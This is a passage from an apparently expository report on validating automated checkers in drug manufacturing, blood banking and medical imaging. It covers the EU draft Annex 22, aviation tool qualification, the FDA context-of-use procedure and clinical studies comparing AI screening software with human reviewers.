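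Most of the remaining rules on test data are meant to keep them independent of the training data. The factory can collect the test data after training has finished or set them aside before it starts. If it sets them aside, the developers must never have had access to them, a log must record who opened or changed them, and no copies may exist elsewhere. The rule also covers the physical objects in the data, so a new photograph of a vial used in training doesn't count as new data unless the features it shows are independent of the earlier ones.

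The draft also requires the factory to record how many times it has used the test data. If an inadequate classifier has a 5% chance of passing and the developers try ten inadequate versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the results are independent. The draft sets no limit on repeated use, so a reviewer has to judge from the count whether a pass is still good evidence that the classifier is adequate.

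Before the test, the factory approves a plan with the pass marks and the calculation method. During the test, the system records which features of each input contributed to the verdict, for instance as a heat map over the photograph, and somebody reviews those features before approving the results. If all the cracked vials in the training set had stood on the same scratched tray, a classifier could have learned to recognise the tray instead of the cracks. It could then score perfectly on a test set with the same flaw, and the heat map might be the only sign of the problem.

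### Undecided verdicts, drift and the operator's part

The factory should consider letting the classifier return "undecided", which is a referral, when its confidence is very low. This is useful for a blurred photograph, but confidence is a poor guide to whether an item belongs to the domain at all. A classifier with only the answers "sound" and "defective" must divide its confidence between them, even when the photograph shows an empty holder.

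Once the classifier is in operation, the draft requires the factory to keep checking the model's performance by its original measures and to check separately whether the inputs still lie within the described range. Input monitoring takes less work because nobody needs to know the right verdict. If the average brightness of the photographs falls by a third, staff can see this the same day, before they know whether the classifier has started to miss cracks. But new defects can appear in photographs that look normal, and only performance monitoring can reveal those. The factory must also carry out an evaluation after any change to the model, the system, the process or the physical objects being examined, and must justify any decision not to retest.

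The draft tolerates less testing only when a human operator makes the decision and the model just gives input, so an unattended checker doesn't qualify. The description of intended use must then include the operator's responsibility, and the factory must monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output.

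The concession can fail even with an operator. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations (departures from the approved process). Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low.

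The tool had been trained at a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It searched for words from its training, such as "sterile", and gave a low or medium rating when they were missing, although some of the deviations should have been rated high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. Bhandari doesn't name the client or say how many ratings were wrong, so we can't tell from this case how common such failures are. But it does show that someone approving items one at a time can miss a domain mismatch that is obvious in a few months of results. Dividing the tests by site, which the draft gives as an example of a subgroup, would probably have exposed the mismatch before the tool was used.

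### The exclusion of language models

The draft covers only static models, which don't change during use, and deterministic ones, which always give the same output for the same input. It says that adaptive and probabilistic models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and it excludes generative AI and large language models from those applications too. Manufacturers may use these models in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the outputs.

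The case against adaptive models is straightforward, because the model in use may no longer be the version that the factory tested. The case against probabilistic models is weaker. Repeating a deterministic test gives the same result, which helps an inspector, but a deterministic classifier that passes a certain cracked vial will pass it every time. A checker with some randomness can still have a measurable error rate, and Drapeau points out that drug manufacturers already validate biological assays whose results vary.

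He finds better reasons for caution in the draft's other requirements. A manufacturer usually can't inspect a language model's training data, so it can't show that the test items weren't in it. The model's explanation of its reasoning is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the verdict. The probability it assigns to its words isn't the probability that they are true. A vendor that hosts the model can also change it without the manufacturer noticing.

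Some of these problems have partial remedies. The draft allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training has finished, which weakens Drapeau's objection that the data's independence can't be proved. Deviation reports written after the developer froze a model can't have been in its training data, although very similar older reports may have been. A manufacturer that runs its own copy of a model can prevent silent updates. Neither remedy makes the model's confidence or explanations more reliable.

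The exclusion is now in doubt. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026), and the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is revising the draft. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications under a strong risk-based framework, but the regulators took no position at the time. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the working group, later told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would decide whether to judge models by their impact and the available safeguards instead of by whether they are deterministic.

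EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for expert evidence and a closed day for the drafters. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions that include what evidence would show that guardrails work, how guardrails stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations. These speakers know the factories well, but many of their associations' members would benefit from a looser rule.

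The exclusion remains a proposal, because the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, as Pharmaceutical Online noted. In February, EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules a final text for delivery to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the publication date.

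### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for conventional software. Engineers use software tools to generate, check and test flight code, and a faulty tool could introduce an error into an aircraft's software or hide one. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, states when a tool needs qualification. Its companion, DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, explains how to qualify it.

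A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires, and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. For example, a code generator needs no qualification if engineers review all the code it writes exactly as they would review handwritten code, but it needs qualification if they skip that review. The same program can therefore need qualification on one project and not on another.

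Under DO-178C, how rigorously a tool must be qualified depends on what the tool could do wrong and how bad a failure of the flight software would be. The standard has five tool qualification levels (TQL), and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping other work | Tool could miss an error |
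|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do in its intended setting and tests that it does so, but doesn't need evidence about how the developer built it. At TQL-1, the developer has to produce evidence about the tool's development comparable to the evidence for the most critical flight software.

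A program that checks whether code follows a style standard belongs in the last column. So does a program that analyses code for arithmetic overflow, if it replaces only a manual search for overflows. If the team also uses the overflow analyser's result to skip some of the tests that feed the software abnormal inputs, the analyser moves to the middle column, because more now depends on it.

A checker for software whose failure could be catastrophic can qualify at the lowest level, TQL-5, presumably because an error it misses still has to get past reviews, tests and other analyses before it reaches an aircraft. An unattended release gate often has nothing comparable behind it, so applying the TQL-5 standard to one would leave out the safeguards that justify that standard. The middle column is a closer comparison, because a technologist's unwritten checks disappear along with the written ones.

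Qualification also applies to a stated use on a particular project. A team that moves a qualified tool to a different project or computing environment must show that the earlier evidence still applies, much as Bhandari's client now must before using its tool at a new site.

### The FDA's context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its draft guidance of January 2025 starts from a model's context of use, which is its specific role and scope in answering a particular question. The guidance was still a draft in March 2026, according to the law firm notice *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), and Drapeau cited the same draft in August.

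The procedure has seven steps. A company first defines the question and then the context of use. It assesses the risk of relying on the model, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan and documents the results, including any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that context.

The risk assessment in the third step has two parts. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one example from the guidance, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so all trial participants had previously stayed in hospital for monitoring after a dose. The company proposes to let a model decide which participants are at low enough risk to go home. Model influence and decision consequence are both high, because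 the model alone decides and a wrong answer could kill a participant.

In another example, a model examines the fill level of every vial on a production line, and the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release. A badly filled vial could still do serious harm, but the model has less influence because the measurements provide independent evidence. Most vials are not sampled, so the measurements wouldn't catch every badly filled one. They are most useful against faults that affect much of a batch.

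If the evidence is inadequate, the company can collect more, add safeguards, change the model, or reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. It can also narrow the context of use. A vial inspector that performs badly on coloured glass might still be adequate for clear glass, provided something stops coloured vials from reaching it.

Annex 22 and the FDA's procedure both require the company to describe the use before judging the model. Annex 22 excludes some technologies from critical uses altogether, while the FDA's procedure scales the evidence to the risk. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* reports that a clear context of use is also the fourth of ten principles for AI in drug development that EMA and the FDA jointly published in January 2026.

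Even with a good credibility assessment, an American drug factory still couldn't remove its reviewers. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes an FDA warning letter from April that requires an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear any output from an AI agent.

### Testing whether one item lies in the domain

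A written domain is useful at a release gate only if something can recognise the items outside it. Chemists have worked on this problem for models that predict a chemical's properties, such as toxicity to fish, from its structure. These models can reduce animal testing, but a model fitted to simple alcohols may be worthless for pesticides. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for judging such models for regulatory use, and the third requires "a defined domain of applicability".

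One common method uses leverage, which measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training data. The model describes each chemical by a few numbers, called descriptors. Let X be a table with one row for each training chemical, a column of ones and a column for each descriptor, and let x be the corresponding row for the new chemical, written as a column. Its leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

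The usual warning limit is h* = 3p/n, where n is the number of training chemicals and p is the number of descriptors plus one. The leverages of the training chemicals always add up to p, so their average is p/n and the limit is three times the average. With a single descriptor, the formula simplifies to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S,

where x now stands for the new chemical's descriptor value, x̄ is the training average and S is the sum of the squared distances of the training values from that average. The limit is then 6/n, and a chemical exceeds it when it lies more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the average.

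The factor of three is a convention and isn't derived from an error rate. If the model is linear and its assumptions hold, the variance of a prediction error is proportional to 1 + h, where h is the chemical's leverage. With 100 training chemicals and one descriptor, the leverage limit is 0.06, and a prediction at that limit has a standard error only about 2% larger than one for a chemical of average leverage. The main danger is that the assumptions may fail where there are few data, which the formula can't measure.

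Leverage can also miss a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose the descriptor is the logarithm of how much more readily a chemical dissolves in fat than in water. Fifty of the training chemicals have a value of 1 and fifty have a value of 5. The average is 3 and S is 400, so every training chemical has a leverage of 0.02. A new chemical with a value of 3 has a leverage of 0.01, the lowest possible, so the method treats it as more typical than any training chemical, even though the nearest ones are 2 units away. The method would accept any value from about −1.5 to 7.5.

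Measuring the distance to the nearest training chemicals would reveal the gap, since the new chemical is 2 units from all of them, which is a hundredfold difference in the underlying ratio. But distance depends on the descriptors, and if they omit a reactive group that makes a chemical toxic, a harmless chemical and a toxic one can have the same coordinates. Even with good descriptors, a small change in structure sometimes causes a large change in effect. A distance limit can also be too strict, because a model that represents the right mechanism may predict well far from its training data.

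A distance limit is best treated as a reason to refer an item. An item that passes resembles the training data in the features somebody chose to measure, but the prediction may still be wrong. To check whether the limit is useful, testers can give the checker items they know are outside its domain and count how many it refers. They should also compare its error rates on items just inside the limit and on items near the centre.

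Some items, such as the unfamiliar haemolysis message at the Mayo Clinic, have no sensible distance. A simpler rule that refers any result with a message not on the approved list would have caught it.

### The electronic crossmatch

Blood banks use this simpler approach, and their domain is unusually narrow. Before a patient receives red cells, the laboratory must make sure the patient's plasma has no antibodies that would attack them. The most dangerous mismatch, which involves the ABO blood groups, can kill. In a serological crossmatch, a technologist mixes the patient's plasma with cells from the donated unit and looks for a reaction. In an electronic crossmatch, a computer compares the recorded blood groups and releases the unit without this test.

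Section 606.151 of the US FDA's blood regulations requires procedures that demonstrate incompatibility between the donor's cell type and the recipient's serum or plasma type. Since a 2001 revision, it has not prescribed a physical test for this, so a laboratory can meet the requirement with software. *Computer Crossmatch*, FDA guidance from 2011, describes how to do so. The agency regulates the software as a medical device.

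The laboratory first checks that the patient qualifies. A current blood sample must test negative for unexpected antibodies, meaning those outside the ABO system. The records must also show no clinically significant antibody in the past, because antibodies can fade below the detectable level and return after a transfusion. If the patient has been pregnant or received blood in the previous three months, the regulations require a sample less than three days old, since new antibodies could have appeared.

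The laboratory then needs two determinations of the patient's ABO group that agree. One comes from the current sample, and the other can come from a second sample or an earlier record. The laboratory also retests the ABO group of the donated unit instead of relying on the label. The computer must hold all of these results and the identities of the patient and the unit, and staff must be able to verify the data they enter. The software must warn staff if the unit's label and retest disagree, or if the unit and the patient are incompatible. The hospital validates the system on site.

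If a patient has a positive antibody screen or a previously detected antibody, the laboratory returns to serological testing. It identifies the antibody, looks for units without the matching antigen and performs a full crossmatch, including an antiglobulin step that reveals antibodies attached to the cells. The laboratory also can't use the electronic method if an ABO discrepancy is unresolved, a second ABO determination is missing or the computer fails.

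Under these conditions, the software has very little to decide. With four patient blood groups and four donor blood groups, there are only 16 combinations, of which nine are compatible and seven are not. Staff can test all 16, so they don't need a statistical argument about rare errors for this part. They still have to test the preconditions, the warnings and the links between records.

The remaining uncertainty is mostly whether the records describe the right patient. If somebody labels a tube with the wrong patient's name, comparing the result with an earlier record catches the mistake only when the two people have different ABO groups. In a population with 45% group O, 40% A, 11% B and 4% AB, two random people share a group about 38% of the time, so the comparison would miss that proportion of these errors. In those cases the patient would still receive ABO-compatible blood, but the antibody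 screen would be somebody else's.

The screen uses cells with the common antigens, so it can also miss an antibody to a rare antigen that the donor happens to carry. A full crossmatch might catch this. But for patients with a negative screen and no past antibodies, many laboratories had already reduced the crossmatch to a quick test that mainly detects ABO incompatibility. The electronic method detects almost as much as that quick test but falls further short of a full crossmatch, so a "no decrease" rule has to name the process that the checker replaces.

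### Evidence for each claim of domain match

The same methods apply to other checkers, although few have such a small decision to make.

| Claim | Document or test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The written domain includes the items that arrive in use | A description approved before testing, compared with a random sample of live items |
| The checker works throughout the domain | Separate results for each important subgroup, with enough defective items in each |
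| The checker is no worse than the process it replaces | Measured error rates for that process, preferably on the same items and by type of defect |
| The results apply to items the checker hasn't seen | Test items collected after training, or access logs and a count of how often the team used them |
| The checker refers items from outside its domain | A trial with deliberately unsuitable items, including unknown codes and missing data |
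| The input describes the right item | An independent second measurement or identity check, such as a second blood group determination |
| The evidence applies to a new site, instrument or version | A change record with a retest, or a written justification for not retesting |
| The domain still matches current decisions | Input monitoring, together with an audit sample whose correct verdicts people have established |

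## Comparisons with human reviewers in medicine and manufacturing

Testers can find out whether a checker is at least as good as the people it would replace by giving both the same items and scoring the results against a reference standard. Drug manufacturers have long done this with machines that inspect vials and syringes. Medical researchers have done it with chest X-rays and mammograms.

### The Knapp test for injectable medicines

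A factory that makes injectable medicines has to inspect every container for particles and damage. European rules let a machine do this if the factory shows that it is "equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods", a phrase Wilco's *Human-Inspired Automated Visual Inspection* quotes from the 2022 version. The most common way to show this is the Knapp test, which Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. The test accounts for the role of chance in inspection. A small particle can drift out of sight, so the same inspector may reject a container on one look and accept it on the next.

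A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma ran the test at its factory in Vernouillet, France. Staff assembled a kit in which 10% of the containers held particles, such as glass, steel or fibres, in several sizes. Five inspectors each examined the kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts per container. Containers that the inspectors rejected at least 70% of the time formed the "reject zone". Staff then ran the kit through the machine 50 times. The machine passed if its average rejection rate for the containers in the reject zone was at least as high as the inspectors'.

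In this invented example, the reject zone has only three containers.

| Container | Rejected by people | Rejected by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Glass fragment | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Steel particle | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Fibre | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The machine passes even though it is worse than people at finding fibres. If 80 of every 100 defective containers on the production line have fibres, ten have glass and ten have steel, people would miss 27 on average and the machine 33 or 34. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide, recommends comparing detection rates by defect category and doesn't require a comparison for each container. Comparing by category would reveal the machine's weakness with fibres if they had their own category, but not if all particles shared one.

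The average also leaves out every container that people reject less than 70% of the time, which seems reasonable for particles that hardly anyone can see. But if people reject a kind of defect half the time, a machine that never rejects it could still pass, even though it would release twice as many containers with that defect as people would.

The average excludes defect-free containers, so a machine that rejected everything would score 100%. A machine can also reject a defective container for the wrong reason. LEO's product had harmless air bubbles, so staff checked the saved images to confirm that the machine had reacted to the particle rather than a bubble. The first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences.

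To reduce this work, LEO used published tables that give the minimum number of passes through the machine. If people and the machine both average 88%, a kit with 80 containers in the reject zone needs 12 passes, and a kit with 30 such containers needs 31 passes. Extra passes measure the rejection rate for the kit's containers more precisely, but they can't show how the machine would handle a kind of defect that the kit lacks.

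### AutoPap and unread cervical slides

Medical regulators have allowed software to clear items without human review since the 1990s. In a Pap test, a laboratory examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. According to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, the FDA first approved NeoPath's AutoPap to rescreen Pap slides that people had already examined. NeoPath then changed the algorithm, and in 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap as a primary screener and archiver.

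The system described in *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* marks slides with a low probability of abnormality "no further review" and ranks slides for human review on a five-point scale. It can also flag a slide to be run again.

Primary screening is much riskier than rescreening because no person examines the slides that the system clears. A rescreening study can't show whether the system is fit to work alone, because it includes only slides that a person called negative and so can't measure how often the system would miss an abnormality that a person would have caught.

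The human standard was not high, however. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* reports that Pap tests detect 50–70% of high-grade precancerous lesions and that agreement between observers is poor. Some lesions are probably missed because no abnormal cells reached the slide, so neither a person nor a machine examining it could find them.

AutoPap stayed in use under a new name, BD FocalPoint. It needed another FDA approval in 2001 before laboratories could use it for a different type of slide preparation.

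### Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

IDx-DR is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. The patient gets the result without a specialist reviewing the photographs.

The FDA authorised the system in 2018 based on a trial sponsored by the manufacturer, IDx. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and scanned the central retina in cross-section. Graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these images to decide who had the disease.

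The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others, against targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below its 85% target. The software could use the photographs of 96.1% of patients.

The software missed about 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy. At these rates, in a population with as much disease as the trial's, about one in 24 patients with a negative result would have more than mild retinopathy. The 198 made up 23.8% of the patients counted, which implies a total of about 830, so about 70 of the people enrolled were left out. If diseased eyes are harder to photograph, leaving these people out could make the software look more accurate than it is.

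The trial's reference standard was unusually good because it used additional images that could reveal disease not visible in the photographs the software received. But the trial didn't compare the software with human reviewers, so it can't show whether a specialist would have missed fewer cases.

That may not matter much for patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. It also mentions a test of a rival system, EyeArt, which had a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease that needed referral across 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. Using consecutive episodes prevents anyone from picking out the easy cases.

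According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the system. The company accepts contractual liability for it in place of the clinicians. The number of clinics reflects demand and does not show how many patients the software wrongly cleared.

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, later paired an improved version with a handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. Instead of relying on the original trial, it funded a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The most recent trials follow a similar design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compares another system, AEYE-DS, with expert graders at a reading centre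 in three studies with more than 1,200 patients in total. Some of the paper's authors work for AEYE Health, which makes the system.

### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Software can also look for chest X-rays that are almost certainly normal, report those itself and refer the rest to a radiologist. Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen tested this in two studies of old X-rays. The first, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), used X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists labelled the X-rays without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements.

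The software was ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* compares ChestLink's results with the radiologists' original reports.

| | ChestLink | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critical X-rays recognised | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| Normal X-rays recognised | 28.0% | 91.8% |

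The researchers call the comparison in the first two rows "not meaningful", although it makes the software look far better than the radiologists. The software only had to avoid misses, while radiologists also have to avoid false alarms. A radiologist willing to flag 72% of normal X-rays could probably match it. The hospitals' reports also don't routinely mention harmless abnormalities, which accounted for 190 of the reports' 299 misses.

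ChestLink called 130 X-rays normal, but ten of them (7.7%) were abnormal. It missed less than 1% of all the abnormal X-rays. Only one of the ten misses was critical, a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain. The original report had also called this X-ray normal, and a CT scan five hours later showed the infection.

The second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), addressed the more useful question of how many X-rays software could release without letting through serious findings. It covered consecutive X-rays of adults at four Danish hospitals from 1 to 12 January 2020. The researchers excluded cases with an insufficient report or a software error, which left 1,961 patients. Chest radiologists labelled 1,231 X-rays "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable", a category that included harmless abnormalities.

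The researchers looked at three thresholds for the software's score. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the percentages in the first two columns below, and the other two columns are approximate figures calculated from those percentages.

| Remarkable X-rays missed | Unremarkable X-rays released | All X-rays released | Share of released X-rays that are remarkable |
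|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 47.1% | 18% | 3% |
| 2% | 52.7% | 21% | 6% |

Moving from the second threshold to the third releases about 40 more unremarkable X-rays and about 12 more remarkable ones, which seems a poor trade.

The researchers also compared how severe the errors were. The original reports had missed 158 remarkable X-rays, so the researchers set the software's threshold so that it missed the same number. A radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. According to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*, 2.2% of the software's verdicts were critical misses, compared with 1.1% for the reports. The rates of clinically significant but not critical misses were 4.1% for the software and 3.6% for the reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

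If a critical miss does ten times as much harm as a clinically significant one, the software's misses would do about 80% more harm than the same number of misses by radiologists. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists taking the patient's clinical situation into account, which the software doesn't do. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than radiologists just to maintain the standard of care. At the three stricter thresholds in the table, the software made fewer critical misses than the radiologists did in their reports.

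Those thresholds still need testing on new X-rays, because the researchers chose them using the same X-rays they used to measure the misses. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, one miss in 1,231 remarkable X-rays would be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 0.4%. Plesner also wants a prospective trial before widespread use. RSNA's accounts of the two studies don't name a funder, but according to the 2024 account, the software's vendor produced the scores by combining its tool's 85 separate predictions.

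### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In 2026, researchers in Córdoba, Spain, published a prospective comparison of two ways to read breast cancer screening mammograms. In standard practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the alternative, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist's review, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

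The researchers applied both strategies to the same 31,301 women. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports that the new strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The company credits the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute with leading the trial but doesn't say who paid for it.

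The extra cancers must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with the software's help, because nobody recalls a woman after the software has called her mammogram normal. A hospital could keep that benefit and have radiologists read the low-scoring mammograms too. To judge the practice of leaving those mammograms unread, we need to know how many cancers it misses and how much time it saves.

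ScreenPoint says that the new strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. If all 11 were among the roughly 20,000 unread mammograms, that is about one missed cancer per 1,800 unread mammograms. In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, so these were probably subtle. Missing 43 fewer cancers should mean detecting 43 more, but the detection rates imply only about 30 more. The 11 may include only cancers in unread mammograms, and the new strategy may have missed others in mammograms that radiologists read.

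A paired comparison like this one also can't count cancers that both strategies miss, at least until they cause symptoms or appear at a later screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German screening programme detected 69.9–71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, so about 28–30% went undetected even though two radiologists read each mammogram.

Following women after screening can reveal cancers that the screening missed. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening and followed them for two years. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the first author, Jessie Gommers,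 says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that the study doesn't support replacing professionals with AI.

Transpara isn't cleared for unattended use in the United States or Europe. ScreenPoint describes that use as investigational.

### How the choice of cases changes the result

A study's results can depend as much on its patients as on the software. In the first Danish study, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal. If ChestLink kept the same error rates in a clinic where only 29% of X-rays were abnormal, it would release 20% of all X-rays instead of 8.5%, and about 1.3% of those released would be abnormal instead of 7.7%.

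*Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024), a much larger study of outpatients, fits this pattern. Of its 14,057 cases, 70.7% had no actionable disease. Another AI tool correctly cleared 20.6% of all cases and wrongly cleared 0.3%, so about 1.5% of those it cleared had actionable disease. It missed no critical findings. The better result doesn't mean this tool is superior to ChestLink, because "no actionable disease" is an easier standard to meet than "normal".

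ChestLink's error rates might differ in the imaginary clinic, though, because sick outpatients tend to have different diseases from hospital patients, and at different stages. In the Danish study, ChestLink had no critical misses among outpatients, but there were too few outpatients to show that its critical miss rate for them is very low.

A study's exclusions can remove difficult cases. ChestLink's study used X-rays taken from back to front, a view that generally requires the patient to stand. Patients too ill to stand usually have theirs taken from front to back. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a later study of the same algorithm, had to exclude front-to-back X-rays because the software's regulatory clearance didn't cover them. A hospital that releases X-ray results without human review needs a rule that refers front-to-back X-rays to a radiologist.

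### How people behave in a study

Human reviewers may also perform differently when they know they are being tested. Shabushnig (2022), in *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products*, recommends testing drug inspectors at the end of a shift, when they are most tired. Posset and colleagues doubt that this works, because inspectors whose jobs depend on the result are nervous, and adrenaline counteracts fatigue.

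If they are right, inspectors do better in the test than at work, and a machine that matches their test results is better than the manual inspection it replaces. The test kits probably also raise inspectors' scores. About 10% of the containers in a kit are defective, while Bioprocess Online (2025) reports about 1% on the line for two antibody drugs. People who find a defect every minute or two are likely to stay more alert than people who find one much less often.

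In radiology, the bias may go the other way. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies that compared AI with people reading mammograms. The review measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. When radiologists read a set of standard mammograms for a study, AI had an AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists had 0.81. But AI did no better than people when researchers compared it with the original readings of consecutive screening patients.

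One possible reason is that radiologists in a study have less at stake, may lack information they would have at work, such as a woman's earlier mammograms, and see many more cancers than usual. This would make AI look better by comparison in reader studies. Another is that historical comparisons favor the original readings. Doctors find many screening cancers because a radiologist recalled the woman, so cancers that radiologists catch are more likely to enter the record than cancers that only the software would have caught. A prospective study in which either the radiologist or the software can trigger a recall avoids much of this bias, as would a silent trial like the one in the NHS, provided someone follows up the disagreements.

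### Disagreement over the right answer

Even the experts who set the reference standard sometimes can't tell whether an item is defective. In *Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products*, Das (2020) works through an example in which three inspectors each examine 100 vials three times. They make 33 false rejections, eight of them in the nine inspections of a single vial that the kit's makers had labelled good.

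Das treats this vial as a borderline case and complains that the Knapp test can't distinguish such cases from mistakes by an inspector. He suggests that experts re-examine the vial and preferably replace it with one that is more obviously good. This makes it easier to tell whether an inspector needs training. But production lines have borderline vials too, so a test kit without them would make both people and machines look more accurate than they are.

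Researchers sometimes use existing reports as the reference standard in large studies because paying experts to relabel everything costs too much. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation of ChestLink that used 82,761 clinical reports, which another program had sorted into categories such as normal. A tumour that both the report and ChestLink missed would count as a correct release, and using more reports doesn't correct such errors.

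### Human error rates as a baseline

The difficulty of deciding who was right also affects estimates of human error, which vary widely. In the two Danish studies, radiologists' reports missed 27.7% and 12.8% of the X-rays that should have been flagged. Yet *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, from a single NHS trust, gives miss rates from 0.02% for rib fractures to 0.92% for emphysema.

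The Danish percentages are shares of abnormal X-rays, but the British ones appear to be shares of all the images examined, most of which wouldn't show the condition in question.

The British figures also leave out findings that both the software and the original radiologist missed, because two senior radiologists reviewed only the cases where the software disagreed with the report. A hospital would set too strict a standard for a new checker if it used these low figures as its baseline, and too lax a standard if it used the Danish 27.7%, because most of the Danish misses were harmless.

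## Experiments on language models and test suites as checkers

Software projects have long used test suites as simple automated checkers. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A project can block any change that fails. If nobody reviews the changes that pass, the project relies on the tests alone to catch bad ones.

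### Changes that pass the tests

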